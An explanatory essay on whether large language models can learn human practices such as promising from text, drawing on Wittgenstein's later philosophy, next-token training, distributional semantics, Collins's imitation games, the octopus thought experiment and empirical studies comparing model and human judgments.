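# Can a language model learn human practice from text, and does it miss what grammar is for?

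## What do "use", "practice" and "grammar" mean, and what does a language model extract?

A large language model is a computer program trained to predict text, and chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude run on one. The training text, called the corpus, can run to trillions of words. People wrote most of it while doing something else, such as selling a car, asking for a recipe, arguing over a referee's decision or apologising to a colleague. Philosophers and AI researchers disagree about what a model learns from this text. Some hold that a program that predicts people's words well enough must have recovered the unstated patterns of use that give those words their meaning. Others, many of them drawing on the philosopher Ludwig Wittgenstein, reply that words have meaning because of what people do with them, and that a record of the words leaves out much of what people do.

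If someone asks a chatbot for a reminder on Thursday and it outputs "I promise", the sentence is good English and fits the conversation. Between two people, those words would also entitle the hearer to rely on the reminder, complain if it never came, or release the speaker from the promise. A speaker who forgot would owe an apology or at least an excuse. A large corpus contains many promises, along with complaints about broken ones and arguments over whether "I'll try" counted as one, so the model has had plenty of evidence about how people use the phrase. Many people would still say that the chatbot has not made a promise, or not quite, but they would find it hard to say what is missing.

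A practice here means a shared, learned way of doing things in which some actions count as correct and others as mistakes. Promising, chess and long division are examples. The dispute about language models is over how much of a practice they can learn from what people have written.

### Meaning as use

In *Philosophical Investigations*, the Austrian-British philosopher Ludwig Wittgenstein (1953) questioned a picture of language he found in Augustine's account of learning to speak as a child. In this picture, words name objects and sentences are strings of names. It works tolerably well for "table" and "bread" but badly for "five". Wittgenstein imagined sending someone to a shop with a slip marked "five red apples". The shopkeeper opens the drawer marked "apples", looks up "red" on a colour chart, and counts aloud to five, taking out one apple of that colour at each number. This description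 shows how the shopkeeper uses "five", so we don't need to ask which object the word stands for.

Wittgenstein then described a builder who calls out "block", "pillar", "slab" or "beam", and an assistant who brings the stone he has learnt to bring at that call. He asked his readers to treat these four words as a complete language. Peter Hacker (2015), in *Forms of Life*, finds that hard to imagine but thinks the difficulty doesn't undermine the example. He seems right, since the example only has to show that understanding "slab" can consist in fetching the right stone when someone calls for it. A pupil may come to associate the word with a slab when a teacher points at one and says "slab", but Wittgenstein observed that the same pointing, combined with a different training, would have produced a quite different understanding. He compared the word to a brake lever, which is a lever only while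 it is connected to the rest of the mechanism and could be anything once detached. He called the words, together with the actions people weave them into, a "language-game".

A variation on Wittgenstein's builders example matters more for language models than the famous version does. Suppose the assistant counts a pile and reports "Five slabs". Later the builder gives the order "Five slabs!" Wittgenstein pointed out that the report and the order could be spoken in the same tone. They differ in the part each plays in what the two men are doing. In writing, they are the same string of characters, except perhaps for an exclamation mark.

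He also listed other language-games, among them making a joke, guessing riddles, testing a hypothesis, cursing and praying, and said he used the term to stress that speaking is part of an activity, or of a "form of life". Shortly afterwards he wrote that "for a large class of cases", though not for all, one can explain the meaning of a word as its use in the language. Later writers turned this remark into the slogan "meaning is use", which leaves out the qualification. Use in this sense covers what a speaker does with the word, in which circumstances, and what others count as a fitting response or a misuse. The word's frequency and the words that appear next to it are at most a part of its use.

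The possibility of misuse is what makes a practice more than a habit. Wittgenstein considered a spectator who watches a game whose rules nobody has written down. The spectator can read the rules off the play, much as a scientist reads a natural law off events. But players also blunder, so how does the spectator tell a blunder from a legal move? By how the players behave around it, was his answer. People who correct a slip of the tongue do so in a characteristic way, and an onlooker could recognise it without knowing their language. A norm, then, is a standard by which a use is right or wrong, and a wrong use can be common. (Whether any amount of past play settles what would be correct in a new case is a harder problem, and the source of the best-known paradox in the book.)

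"Form of life" is the vaguest of these terms, and Hacker counts only three occurrences of it in the *Investigations*. It is easiest to understand through his account of measuring. People who use metre rules agree that this rod is one metre long. That agreement would be useless unless they also agreed to lay the rod alongside the table, line up the ends and read off the number. They must also mostly get the same results. If no two people ever got the same figure for the same table, there would soon be no such thing as measuring. None of this is agreement in opinion, since two people can share the technique and still dispute how long the table is. They can have that dispute only because they share the technique. Wittgenstein said that mathematicians do not come to blows over whether someone has followed a rule, and he treated this lack of dispute as part of the framework that lets language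 work.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Ludwig Wittgenstein* reports that scholars disagree about how widely a form of life is shared. Some think forms of life are local and change with culture and history, while others think the phrase refers to a background of behaviour common to all human beings. The difference matters for machines because a foreigner can learn local customs partly by reading, but the universal background includes reactions that nobody had to learn. Wittgenstein suggested that a child first cries when hurt, and that adults then teach the child words that take the place of crying. A program has no crying for the words to replace, and it is not obvious that more text would help.

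### Two senses of "grammar"

Linguists use "grammar" to mean the rules by which people form words and combine them into sentences. "Three men was working" breaks the rule that a verb must agree with its subject. The rules also cover parts of speech. "Till" can be a conjunction, as in "wait till he arrives", or a verb, as in "till the soil", and a verb can't fill the place of a conjunction in a sentence, or the reverse.

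Wittgenstein used "grammar" more widely, for the rules that settle what it makes sense to say. Wrisley, in *Rules, Language & Reality*, gives the example "4 meters is a length". A child who hears that something is four metres and asks whether that is heavy has not yet learnt what "metres" is used for. The question breaks no rule about agreement or word order, and the child has no fact about the object wrong. Wittgenstein's own example, "One plays patience by oneself", tells a learner what people call "patience". No survey of card players could overturn it, because a game for four would not be called patience.

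The philosopher G. E. Moore, who attended Wittgenstein's lectures, thought Wittgenstein used the word "grammar" oddly. Moyal-Sharrock (2023) retells their exchange in *Wittgenstein's grammar*. Moore granted that "Three men was working" is a misuse of grammar, but he could not see how someone who says there are two colours in one spot of the visual field at the same time makes the same kind of mistake. Wittgenstein replied that both kinds of rule are rules in the same sense, because each excludes something that it makes no sense to say, and that philosophers just happened to have argued about some of these rules and not others. Moyal-Sharrock agrees with Wittgenstein and holds that he stretched the ordinary notion of grammar without replacing it.

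That may be right as a reading of Wittgenstein, but Moore's distinction is still worth keeping for language models, because correct syntax and sense can each occur without the other. A foreigner who says "three men was working" makes perfect sense, and a program could get every verb ending right and still produce the question "Is four metres heavy?"

Rules of grammar, in Wittgenstein's sense, are not a special list of sentences that one could search for in a corpus, because, as Wrisley points out, a sentence's function depends on the occasion. "This flower is red" gives a rule for the word "red" when said to a child who is learning the colours, while much the same sentence about a shirt gives information when said to a colour-blind adult who wants to know its colour.

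Wittgenstein also distinguished a word's "surface grammar" from its "depth grammar". Surface grammar is the way the word is used in constructing a sentence, the part of its use that we can hear. Depth grammar is the rest of its use. His example was the verb "to mean". Someone can mean something without thinking of it, even though "I meant Anna" and "I was thinking of Anna" look like reports of similar mental processes. A teacher who tells a pupil to write out the even numbers from 2, for example, means the pupil to write 200 in the hundredth place, but may never have thought about that place. We can also ask how long someone was thinking about Anna, but "How long were you meaning her?" has no answer, because meaning something doesn't take time.

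A language model may learn some depth grammar as well as surface grammar. Surface grammar concerns how a sentence is constructed, but current models predict each word from thousands of earlier ones, which may include the questions, objections and explanations that followed a remark. People write "how long have you been thinking about leaving?" but don't write the same question with "meaning" in place of "thinking", so part of the depth grammar of these verbs shows up in the co-text (the surrounding text). Experiments are needed to determine how large a part, and whether the co-text also conveys what the rule is for is a separate dispute. The stone, the ruler and the person waiting for Thursday's reminder belong to the surrounding situation, not the co-text, and they get into a corpus only so far as somebody wrote about them.

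### Predicting the next token

The idea that meaning is use also has a history in computer science. *Witgenstein's influence on artificial intelligence* (Molino and Tagliabue, 2023) traces a line, indirect in places, from Wittgenstein's Cambridge course of 1933–34 to present-day language models. One link is Margaret Masterman, who took the course and later founded a research unit that worked on machine translation. Along the way, "use" came to mean the words that tend to appear around a given word, a narrower but practical definition because neighbouring words are easy to collect and need no labelling. Molino and Tagliabue acknowledge that Wittgenstein meant more than this. They note that even the builders' game mixes words inextricably with activity outside language, and that much of what people do with words, such as promising, greeting and joking, is not description.

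A program first cuts the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The model then computes the probability that each token in its vocabulary comes next, given the tokens so far. *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026) gives the example of a model continuing "So long and thanks for", which assigns "all" a probability of 0.44, "the" 0.33, "your" 0.15 and "that" 0.08. To generate text, the program picks a token according to these probabilities, adds it to the end and runs the model again. If it adds "all", the most probable next token is "the", at 0.77.

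Training uses the same probabilities but checks them against a text that already exists. At each position the program looks at the token that in fact came next and takes the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave it. This number is the loss. It is near zero if the model gave the actual token a probability near one, and it grows quickly as that probability shrinks. Suppose the text in the corpus continues "all the". With natural logarithms, the loss is −log 0.44 ≈ 0.82 for "all" and −log 0.77 ≈ 0.26 for "the", an average of 0.54. Had the first word been "that", its loss would have been −log 0.08 ≈ 2.53. For a stretch of text with T predictions, the quantity to minimise is

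$$L = -\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} \log p(w_{t+1} \mid w_1, \ldots, w_t)$$

where the w's are the tokens in order. The training program changes the model's internal numbers slightly, in whichever direction lowers this average, and repeats the operation across the corpus. This stage is called pretraining.

The training loss by itself does not separate what is correct from what is merely frequent. It depends only on the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next, and has no term for whether that token was true, polite or correct. Jurafsky and Martin list some things that a model could learn from prediction, including that "The square root of 4 is" leads to "2" and, if the model sees enough sentences of that kind, that "The professor said that" leads to "he". Both may be excellent predictions, but only the first is also correct by the rules of a practice. In arithmetic, 2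 is the right answer and 3 would be a mistake however many people wrote it, whereas no rule makes professors male.

A trained model may still separate them. Corpora also contain marked homework, corrections and complaints about people who assume that professors are men, and a model that predicts those passages well must in some way track what people treat as a mistake. But it has to infer the norm from what people happened to write around the mistakes, like the spectator at the game but without being able to see the players.

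The other feature is that a bad guess in pretraining doesn't change the text that follows. After each prediction, the program discards the model's guess, puts the real token in its place and moves on, which engineers call teacher forcing. If the assistant on the building site brings a beam when the builder called for a slab, the builder shouts, points or sends him back, whereas a bad guess in pretraining only raises the loss a little.

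### After pretraining

The language models people talk to have usually been trained further after pretraining, in stages together known as post-training. Jurafsky and Martin describe two of these stages. In instruction tuning, the model trains on pairs of instructions and suitable responses, with the same loss as in pretraining. In preference alignment, it trains on pairs of possible responses to one prompt, with one response labelled as accepted and the other as rejected, usually by a person. In their example, the prompt is a question about how to embezzle money, the accepted response declines to help, and the rejected one recommends fake expense reports. Developers also use rewards that a program can check automatically. For example, the model receives a reward if the code it writes passes its tests.

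Anthropic's system card for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, a technical document from September 2026, lists their training data as text from the public internet, public and private datasets, and synthetic data that other models generated. Post-training then aimed to fit the models' behaviour to a statement of values that Anthropic calls Claude's constitution. Anthropic also engages crowd workers to choose between responses and look for weaknesses. The synthetic data is a minor problem for both sides of the argument, since they tend to treat a corpus as simply a record of what people have said.

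Post-training adds judgments of the model's own output, which pretraining lacks. Wittgenstein described teaching a pupil to continue a pattern: the teacher does it, the pupil does it after him, and the teacher guides him with signs of agreement, rejection and encouragement. Preference training works roughly this way, but a rater typically compares two finished responses and then moves on to the next pair. Software tests return only a pass or a fail. It is debatable whether either corrects a model the way a teacher corrects a child.

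Models also act through tools. They run searches, execute programs and edit files. *Claude Fable 5.2*, Anthropic's page about its newer model, reports that in the company's own tests the model could carry on engineering work for days and coordinate hundreds of subordinate agents, sometimes more than a thousand. In this kind of work, what a model writes does have effects, and they can shape what it writes next. If a command fails, the error message becomes part of the text from which the model continues. One agent also gives orders that another carries out, somewhat as Wittgenstein's builder calls "Slab!" and his assistant brings one.

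"Pattern extraction from a corpus" is a fair description of pretraining but a poor one of the systems people use in 2026. A proof that prediction alone could never produce some ability therefore doesn't show that a current chatbot lacks it, and a chatbot that has the ability may not have learned it from the corpus.

### Representing, continuing, taking part

"Does the chatbot understand promising?" runs together three questions that need different evidence.

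One question is whether a model can represent the practice of promising. To do so, it would have to distinguish a promise from a prediction or a threat and explain what usually releases a person from a promise. Books already contain some of this information, and an anthropologist can give this kind of account of customs that she would never adopt.

Another question is whether a model can continue the practice correctly in cases it was never shown, which philosophers call "going on". Suppose a man promises to water his neighbour's plants, and the neighbour swaps them all for plastic ones before leaving. Competent speakers will mostly agree on whether the man breaks his promise by staying at home, though few of them have met the case or could state a rule that covers it. Being able to go on is therefore different from being able to state the rules. Wittgenstein remarked that a person can learn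 a game by watching and playing without ever formulating its rules.

The remaining question is whether a model takes part in the practice. A participant is someone whose moves others can challenge and correct, and whom they can hold to account. A spectator who has worked out all the rules of a game and can name the best next move is still not playing. But children make promises and get into trouble for breaking them well before they can explain what a promise is.

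A low loss on new text is fairly good evidence that a model represents much of what people do with words. It is weaker evidence that the model would continue the practice correctly in new cases, and it gets weaker the further those cases are from anything in the corpus. It has almost no bearing on whether the model takes part in the practice. To judge that, one has to look at whether anyone is entitled to rely on the chatbot's "I promise", and who is responsible if the promised reminder doesn't come on Thursday.

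## Why would text carry the practice that produced it?

The case that a model can learn a practice from text comes down to three premises:

1. A practice makes some utterances likelier than others in a given situation.
2. These differences leave traces in what people write.
3. To predict the text better, a model must represent whatever produces the differences.

If all three premises hold, a model that predicts well enough will represent the practice, even though nobody gave it the rules. It is hard to deny that practices shape what people say, or that this shows in writing. Novels and advice columns, for example, are full of broken promises and the apologies that follow. The premise about prediction most needs an argument, and part of that argument is mathematical.

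### What a lower loss requires

Take a passage c that breaks off at some point. Let r(w | c) be the rate at which people's writing continues c with the token w, and let p(w | c) be the probability that the model gives to w. The expected loss after c is the average of −log p over the ways people might continue, and it splits into two parts:

$$-\sum_w r(w \mid c)\log p(w \mid c) \;=\; -\sum_w r(w \mid c)\log r(w \mid c) \;+\; \sum_w r(w \mid c)\log\frac{r(w \mid c)}{p(w \mid c)}$$

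The first sum on the right is the entropy of the text, which measures how unpredictable people are at that point. It doesn't contain p, so training can't lower it. The other sum is the divergence between text and model. It is never negative, and it is zero only if the model's probabilities equal people's rates for every token. A model can therefore improve only by reducing the divergence.

Suppose an apology follows in 60% of passages where someone has broken a promise and in 10% of passages where someone's forecast was wrong, and the two kinds of passage are equally common. A model that predicts an apology with 60% probability after broken promises and 10% after wrong forecasts has an average loss of 0.50, all of it entropy. If the model can't distinguish the two kinds of passage, its best prediction is 35% every time, and its average loss is 0.65. The extra 0.15 is divergence, which the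 model can remove only by distinguishing broken promises from wrong forecasts.

That is still some way short of representing the practice of promising. A model that relied only on the word "promised" would predict badly when people bind themselves with "You can count on me" or make a threat with "I promise you'll regret this", and its loss would go up. Memorising the corpus doesn't help much with new text either, because most passages longer than a sentence or two occur only once. Training therefore pushes a model away from these shortcuts and towards whatever general pattern lies behind the apologies.

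The formula constrains the probabilities a model outputs but not how the model computes them. A large enough set of shortcuts could give nearly the same probabilities as an understanding of promising, so it is too strong to say that the model "must represent" the practice. The mathematics does support the weaker claim that representing the practice would lower the loss once simpler ways of lowering it run out.

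### The company words keep

Linguists were using text to study meaning long before anyone could train a large model. In 1954 the American linguist Zellig Harris argued in *Distributional Structure* that words with different meanings also occur in different surroundings. The British linguist J. R. Firth wrote in 1957 that "you shall know a word by the company it keeps". In the same essay, Firth quoted Wittgenstein on use, and he treated a word's usual neighbours as only one part of its meaning, along with the social situation in which people say it. Computer scientists kept only the neighbours. Their distributional hypothesis holds that words that occur in similar contexts tend to have similar meanings.

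A toy corpus is enough to show the method. Count how often each word on the left occurs within a few words of each word along the top:

| | broke | kept | weather | revised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| promise | 8 | 6 | 0 | 1 |
| vow | 4 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| forecast | 0 | 0 | 7 | 4 |

Each row is now a list of coordinates, so we can measure how closely two rows point in the same direction. To do this, we multiply the matching entries, add the results, and divide by the lengths of the two rows. For "promise" and "vow" this gives (8×4 + 6×3) / (10.05 × 5) ≈ 0.995, where 1 means exactly the same direction. For "promise" and "forecast" it gives (1×4) / (10.05 × 8.06) ≈ 0.05. "Promise" and "vow" score as near-synonyms even if they never appear in the same sentence. Larger systems usually learn the coordinates by prediction instead of counting, and engineers call a word's list of coordinates its embedding.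 The method is crude, since "hot" and "cold" appear around much the same words but are opposites.

Durt, Froese and Fuchs (2023) argue in *Against AI Understanding and Sentience* that meaning doesn't exist apart from the use of language, and that much of it lies in patterns of use that speakers share. A model can capture the "statistical contours" of those patterns, and with them some of the meaning. They compare both human and machine writing to a collage, which rearranges phrases and patterns from earlier texts into something new. When they asked GPT-3, a language model from 2020, whether it had had any strange experiences, it produced a believable account of anxiety and intrusive thoughts during the Covid pandemic. They argue that people's reports of such experiences are more patterned than people like to think, so a program can produce one without having been anxious.

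Durt and colleagues accept the distributional hypothesis only in part, because a corpus holds only writing and transcripts, and readers supply much of the missing context. This position seems sensible, but the idea that a program's output is a collage of familiar phrases explains some successes better than others. It explains a plausible survey answer well, since almost any familiar arrangement of phrases will do. It explains less well how a program could correctly answer a question nobody had asked before, because most of those arrangements would be wrong.

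### What people learn from talk alone

Colour is a hard test of how much people can learn from language, because people born blind can learn about it only from what others say. John Locke supposed that they might pick up the odd fact, such as that marigolds are yellow, without understanding colour. Kim, Aheimer and colleagues (2021), in *Shared understanding of color among sighted and blind adults*, found nearly the reverse. Their blind participants were less likely than sighted ones to say that a banana is yellow or a stop sign red. But both groups judged that two bananas, or two stop signs, are more likely to be the same colour than two cars, and they gave similar explanations. Barratt reports for the British Psychological Society that blind participants could also make such inferences about unfamiliar objects, based only on what kind of thing each was. This is a small example of applying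 a practice correctly to new cases, which they almost certainly learned to do through language.

Blind people also learn from conversation and touch. *Implicit Communication of Word Meaning Through Co-occurrence*, by van Paridon and Lupyan, tests whether text alone would be enough. It uses ratings from 12 people blind from birth and 20 sighted people, who placed nine colour words on 17 scales, such as cold to hot and unripe to ripe. The blind participants agreed with one another somewhat less than the sighted ones did, but the two groups' ratings were very similar. The researchers then trained a simple word-embedding program on a corpus of fiction and measured where each colour word fell along a line between the two ends of each scale, such as "cold" and "hot". These positions predicted both groups' ratings, with a standardised effect of 0.40 for the sighted and 0.33 for the blind. These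 effects are moderate, but the program was far simpler than a language model and learned only from text.

The association between "blue" and "cold" runs largely through third words, as the one between "promise" and "vow" does in the toy corpus, so the model can learn it even if nobody has stated it. When van Paridon and Lupyan removed every sentence that contained both a colour word and a scale word, including phrases like "blue with cold", they cut about 1% of the corpus and the predictions hardly changed. The predictions got much worse when they removed sentences containing the linking words that volunteers had suggested for each pair, such as "ice" for blue and cold. That cut took out 31% of the corpus, but the loss of data alone doesn't explain the damage, because a different cut took out 80% and did less harm.

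The gaps in blind people's knowledge tend to be in the details. *Haptic Compensation in Blind People's Conceptual Representations* describes a comparison in which blind and sighted people agreed that elephants and rhinos are larger than bears and cows, but only the sighted judged bears to be larger than cows. Barilari, de Heering and colleagues (2018), in *Is Red Heavier Than Yellow Even for Blind?*, found that early blind people share the odd intuition that red is heavier than yellow, but hold it less strongly. People rarely say whether a bear is bigger than a cow, so we would expect gaps like this if the knowledge comes from what others mention.

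Understanding a skilled practice takes much more than understanding colour. The boldest claims about practices come from Harry Collins, a sociologist at Cardiff University who has spent decades among physicists who search for gravitational waves (ripples in space-time). By the late 1990s he could discuss their technical problems with them, though he couldn't do the calculations or build the apparatus. He called this ability interactional expertise, and the ability to do the work contributory expertise.

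The idea goes back to a dispute about artificial intelligence, recounted in *Expertise Revisited I* (Collins and Evans, 2015). The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus argued that computers could not be intelligent without bodies. The AI researcher Douglas Lenat replied with the case of Madeleine, a woman who was almost totally disabled from birth but spoke fluently. Collins responded by separating the community from the individual. There would be no talk about tennis if nobody could play it, but one person can learn the talk, and with it an understanding of the game, without ever holding a racket. He didn't think computers could do the same, because he held that nobody could socialise them. In *Studies of Expertise and Experience*, Collins (2016) even conjectures that someone blind and in a wheelchair from birth could in principle understand tennis as well as a lifelong player, purely by talking with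 players. He allows that an early disability might affect how the brain develops and so limit the claim.

"Understand" here means being able to answer questions about a practice and make technical judgments as well as a practitioner. Collins and Evans think conversation can teach someone this much, but they say explicitly that it can't teach anyone to carry out the practice.

Collins and colleagues tested this with imitation games, based on the parlour game that Alan Turing adapted for his test. A judge questions two hidden people and tries to tell which one belongs to a group and which is pretending to. *Experiments with interactional expertise* (2006) reports the first of these games, including some with colour-blind people. The researchers predicted that colour-blind people would pass as colour-seeing, because they have listened to colour talk all their lives, and that people with normal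 vision would fail to pass as colour-blind, because they have heard little from colour-blind people. The paper found that, in general, people well versed in a group's language were indistinguishable from full members, and people who weren't could be told apart. In games of the same design with blind and sighted people, the blind did better at passing as sighted than the sighted did at passing as blind, by 86% to 13%, according to Collins.

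Collins also played the game himself. A gravitational-wave physicist sent seven technical questions to him and to another specialist, and nine more specialists read both sets of answers, knowing that one set was his. Seven couldn't tell which, and two picked Collins as the physicist. *An 'Imitation Game' concerning gravitational wave physics* (Collins, 2016) describes a more elaborate rerun in 2015, with eight new questions and a maximum score of 32. Four specialists marked the answers and gave Collins 25, against an average of 27 for three gravitational-wave physicists. Three astronomers and astrophysicists from the same department averaged 19, and two social scientists who knew his work averaged 17. Two social scientists without that background also marked the answers and gave every group between 17 and 20, so people outside a practice may be poor judges of who understands it.

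Collins's scores are impressive for a man without a physics degree, but the rules helped him. The organisers banned mathematical questions and edited out obvious signs of personal style. *Spot the physicist*, a critical review in Physics World, objects that mathematics is central to the work, and argues that a physicist from another field would referee a technical paper better than a sociologist who could pass the test. The 2015 scores partly answer this objection, since physicists from neighbouring fields did clearly worse than Collins, though the questions required no calculation. The games therefore support the idea that people can learn the qualitative part of a science from talk, but they don't show whether that part is enough to make sound judgments about the rest.

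An independent test gave more mixed results. Arsal, Suss and colleagues (2021), in *The Modified Imitation Game*, asked eight blind and eight sighted people to describe how they would cross a street, once truthfully and once pretending to belong to the other group. A further 221 people, some of them blind, judged the descriptions one at a time. The researchers measured success with d′, a statistic that is zero for guessing. Blind judges were best at spotting sighted pretenders (0.94), as Collins would predict. But sighted judges also spotted blind pretenders at well above chance (0.67), contrary to his theory. Length may have helped the blind judges, because truthful blind descriptions averaged 338 words and sighted imitations only 184. It can't have helped the sighted judges much, since the descriptions they had to separate were about equally short. Despite a lifetime of hearing sighted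 people talk, the blind participants had apparently not learned quite how sighted people think about crossing a road, which sighted people seldom discuss.

### What leaves no trace

Suppose workers in one building yard call the broad flat stones "slabs" and the long narrow ones "beams", while workers in another yard use the words the other way round. The only writing from either yard is a record of the calls, and the two records match. Then r is the same for both yards, and every model has the same expected loss on both. However well a model predicts the calls, it can't represent one yard's practice as opposed to the other's. The same is true of any two practices that leave the same text.

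How much this matters depends on what else people write. Once someone in the first yard writes that two slabs were enough to cover the floor, the texts start to differ, and a model can learn from the difference. A corpus of trillions of words probably contains enough remarks like this to show how slabs and beams are used. A model is more likely to miss things that people don't write down because everyone involved already knows them.

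Collins gives the example of a 1996 paper in which the physicist Joseph Weber claimed to have found a correlation between gravitational waves and gamma-ray bursts. To an outsider, the result looked as if it could win a Nobel Prize. Collins asked around and found that he himself was the only person who had read the paper, because Weber had lost so much credibility among specialists that they ignored whatever he published. Nearly twenty years later, an automated program that screens physics preprints still found nothing unusual about it. The lack of citations is a faint trace of the specialists' judgment, since papers also go uncited for more ordinary reasons.

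Collins's own expertise also faded once he stopped mixing with the physicists. In the 2015 game he marked down the specialists' answers about underground detectors because he was sure they had the reason wrong. They were right, and his explanation was about ten years out of date. He thought he could have caught up on the physics with a few emails, but that knowing whom to take seriously takes years of acquaintance. A corpus can contain rather little of that knowledge even if it includes last week's papers.

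Even when a feature of a practice leaves traces in text, it affects the average loss only in proportion to how often it changes the next token. In the apology example, telling promises from forecasts lowered the loss by 0.15. If that choice comes up once in a million tokens, it lowers the average loss by 0.00000015, and a model will probably learn a lot about more frequent patterns, such as comma use, first. These frequencies also depend on how often people write about something, which can differ greatly from how often they do it. People write about betrayals far more often than about somebody who promised to buy milk and then bought it. Experiments are needed to show how much models have recovered despite these obstacles.

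### The octopus on the cable

The best-known objection to the recovery argument would apply even if the corpus had no gaps. The computational linguists Emily Bender and Alexander Koller present it as a story in *Climbing towards NLU* (2020). Two English speakers are stranded on separate islands and exchange messages through an undersea telegraph cable. A highly intelligent octopus taps the cable. It knows no English and has never seen the islands, but it is very good at statistics, and in time it can predict how one castaway will reply to the other. Then it cuts the cable and starts answering in that castaway's place.

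The octopus handles small talk well, and when the remaining castaway sends plans for a coconut catapult, it can get by with a compliment. But when she says a bear is chasing her and asks how to make a weapon from some sticks, it has nothing useful to send, since it doesn't know what a bear or a stick is.

The story rests on Bender and Koller's definition of meaning as the relation between expressions and what speakers intend to communicate by them. Because those intentions concern things outside language, Bender and Koller conclude that a system given only the expressions "cannot in principle learn meaning", as Durt and colleagues quote them.

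The bear example is the weaker half of Bender and Koller's octopus argument. The octopus can't tell a castaway how to fight off a bear because it has learned only from two castaways' messages, a tiny corpus with nothing in it about fighting off animals. If it had every survival manual ever written, it could send good advice, as current chatbots do. Bender and Koller can reply that it still wouldn't know what its advice was about, and more text wouldn't answer that objection. Durt and colleagues object to the clean division between form and meaning. They ask how an octopus that had learned only form could rearrange it into new messages that make sense. They grant that Wittgenstein's "use" means use in the real world, but deny that the distribution of words in a corpus is independent of that use.

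In 1990 the cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad posed the symbol grounding problem: if a system defines its symbols only by means of other symbols, how do any of them come to mean something? It is like trying to learn Chinese from a Chinese–Chinese dictionary. In *Pragmatic Norms Are All You Need*, a paper from the 2024 EMNLP conference on language processing, the philosopher Reto Gubelmann argues that natural language has this problem only on a correspondence theory of meaning, on which a word is meaningful because it stands for something in the world or the mind. If meaning is instead a matter of norms of use, words don't have to be attached to things before they can mean anything, and the question is whether a system uses them properly. In a 2022 paper quoted in *Large Language Models and the Philosophy of Language Games*, he had already described embeddings as "mathematically powerful ways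 to register the use of words".

This is a good reply to the argument as Bender and Koller stated it. Anyone persuaded by Wittgenstein's shopkeeper already accepts that "five" doesn't need an object to stand for, and shouldn't demand one from a machine. But the same reader also accepts that "slab" gets its meaning from what the builders do with slabs, and the octopus does nothing with coconuts. The reader can therefore object, without relying on a correspondence theory of meaning, that the octopus can promise in flawless English to send coconuts without ever having handled one or kept a promise.

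## Which parts of human practice have models recovered, and which are missing?

Language models have recovered much of what people know about colours, sounds and good manners, at least when asked directly. They do worse on bodily action and on how customs differ between societies. They may also lack much of what specialists tell only one another, but this claim is supported more by argument than by tests of models.

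### Sights, sounds and movements

Marjieh, Sucholutsky and colleagues (2023), in *Large language models predict human sensory judgments across six modalities*, asked three OpenAI models, GPT-3, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, to rate how similar pairs of colours, musical notes or flavours are. The prompts were text-only, so a colour appeared as a web colour code, such as #FF0000 for red. Each prompt included three human ratings as examples. The models' ratings were then correlated with people's, where 1 means that the two sets rise and fall exactly together and 0 means that they are unrelated. The correlations reached 0.92 for pitch, 0.89 for loudness and for colour, 0.57 for consonants, 0.54 for taste and 0.42 for timbre, the quality that distinguishes a violin from a trumpet on the same note. The figure for consonants is better than it looks, because two halves of the human group correlated with each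 other at only 0.46.

People used to Western music hear notes an octave apart as especially alike, and the models' ratings jumped at exactly twelve semitones, an octave. But this is in any music textbook, and GPT-4 mentioned octaves when the researchers asked it to explain its ratings. The result may therefore show that the models learned some music theory rather than unstated patterns in how people talk about sound. The models did worst on timbre, which has no theory as simple as the octave.

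The textbook explanation works less well for naming colours. People and models named 330 colours in English and in Russian, choosing from fifteen names in each language. Russian has separate everyday words for light blue (*goluboj*) and darker blue (*sinij*). GPT-4 was given the same colour codes in both languages, but in Russian it divided the blues as Russian speakers do, though in a slightly different place. Its most common answer was *goluboj* for 33 colours and *sinij* for 18, compared with 26 and 29 for Russian speakers. In English it overused "turquoise", which was its most common answer for 46 colours, compared with 15 for people.

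In a larger study of words, models matched people least well on bodily action. *Large language models without grounding recover non-sensorimotor but not sensorimotor features* (Xu, Peng and colleagues, 2025) compared people's ratings of 4,442 words with those of GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and two Google models, PaLM and Gemini. Seven of the scales covered general matters, such as how good or how exciting a thing is. Six covered the senses, and five covered parts of the body, such as how far people experience the thing through actions of the foot or leg. The study tested whether each model agreed with individual people less well than those people agreed with one another. It found no credible sign of a shortfall in 16 of 28 comparisons on the general scales, 4 of 24 on the senses and 2 of 20 on bodily action. The six for the senses and bodily action all came from GPT-4. An earlier version of the study,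 *Does Conceptual Representation Require Embodiment?* (Xu, Peng and colleagues, 2023), reported that both OpenAI models' ratings of how good or bad things are correlated with people's at above 0.90. For the foot and leg, the correlation was 0.38 for GPT-3.5 and 0.58 for GPT-4.

These ratings measure what people associate with a word, which is different from bodily skill. Someone who has never kicked a ball could rate "kick" the same way a footballer does. *Contextualized sensorimotor norms* also mentions a later experiment in which extra training on some of the human ratings substantively improved models' performance, so the shortfall may partly be due to unfamiliarity with the scales.

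The models in these studies are now old. Chlapanis, Menis Mastromichalakis and Papadimitriou (2026), in *The Grounding Gap*, tested 21 more, including Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. In one test, they asked how strongly 751 nouns relate to things like touch, emotion and morality. The best model correlated with people at 0.76, not far below an estimated ceiling of 0.89, and larger models did better. They also gave the models abstract nouns and asked for whatever came to mind. They sorted the answers into bodily experience, feelings, social matters and word associations, then compared the models' mix for each noun with people's. No model scored above 0.37, whereas two groups of people would agree at about 0.97, and larger models did no better. The models gave more word associations than people did and fewer feelings, whereas a person asked about art might mention awe or a favourite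 concert.

In that experiment, people answered about German words and the models about English translations, but a second experiment with different words found nearly the same gap, 0.33 against 0.91. The models seem to have the information but not to use it as people do unless asked for it. Post-training may be part of the reason, because developers train chatbots to explain things, and a chatbot asked about justice is likely to produce something like a dictionary entry.

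### Manners at home and abroad

Rules about everyday conduct are a better test of practice than word ratings, because some conduct counts as wrong. Few people write these rules down. Strimling, Karlsson and colleagues (2025), in *AI Models Exceed Individual Human Accuracy in Predicting Everyday Social Norms*, combined 37 kinds of behaviour with 15 situations to make 555 scenarios, such as laughing at a job interview or crying on a bus. They had ratings from 555 Americans, who each rated 50 scenarios from 0 (extremely inappropriate) to 9 (extremely appropriate). The researchers asked models to estimate the average rating for each scenario. GPT-4.5's estimates accounted for 89% of the variation in the real averages, compared with 91% for GPT-5 and 82% for Claude Sonnet 4, the weakest of the four models tested.

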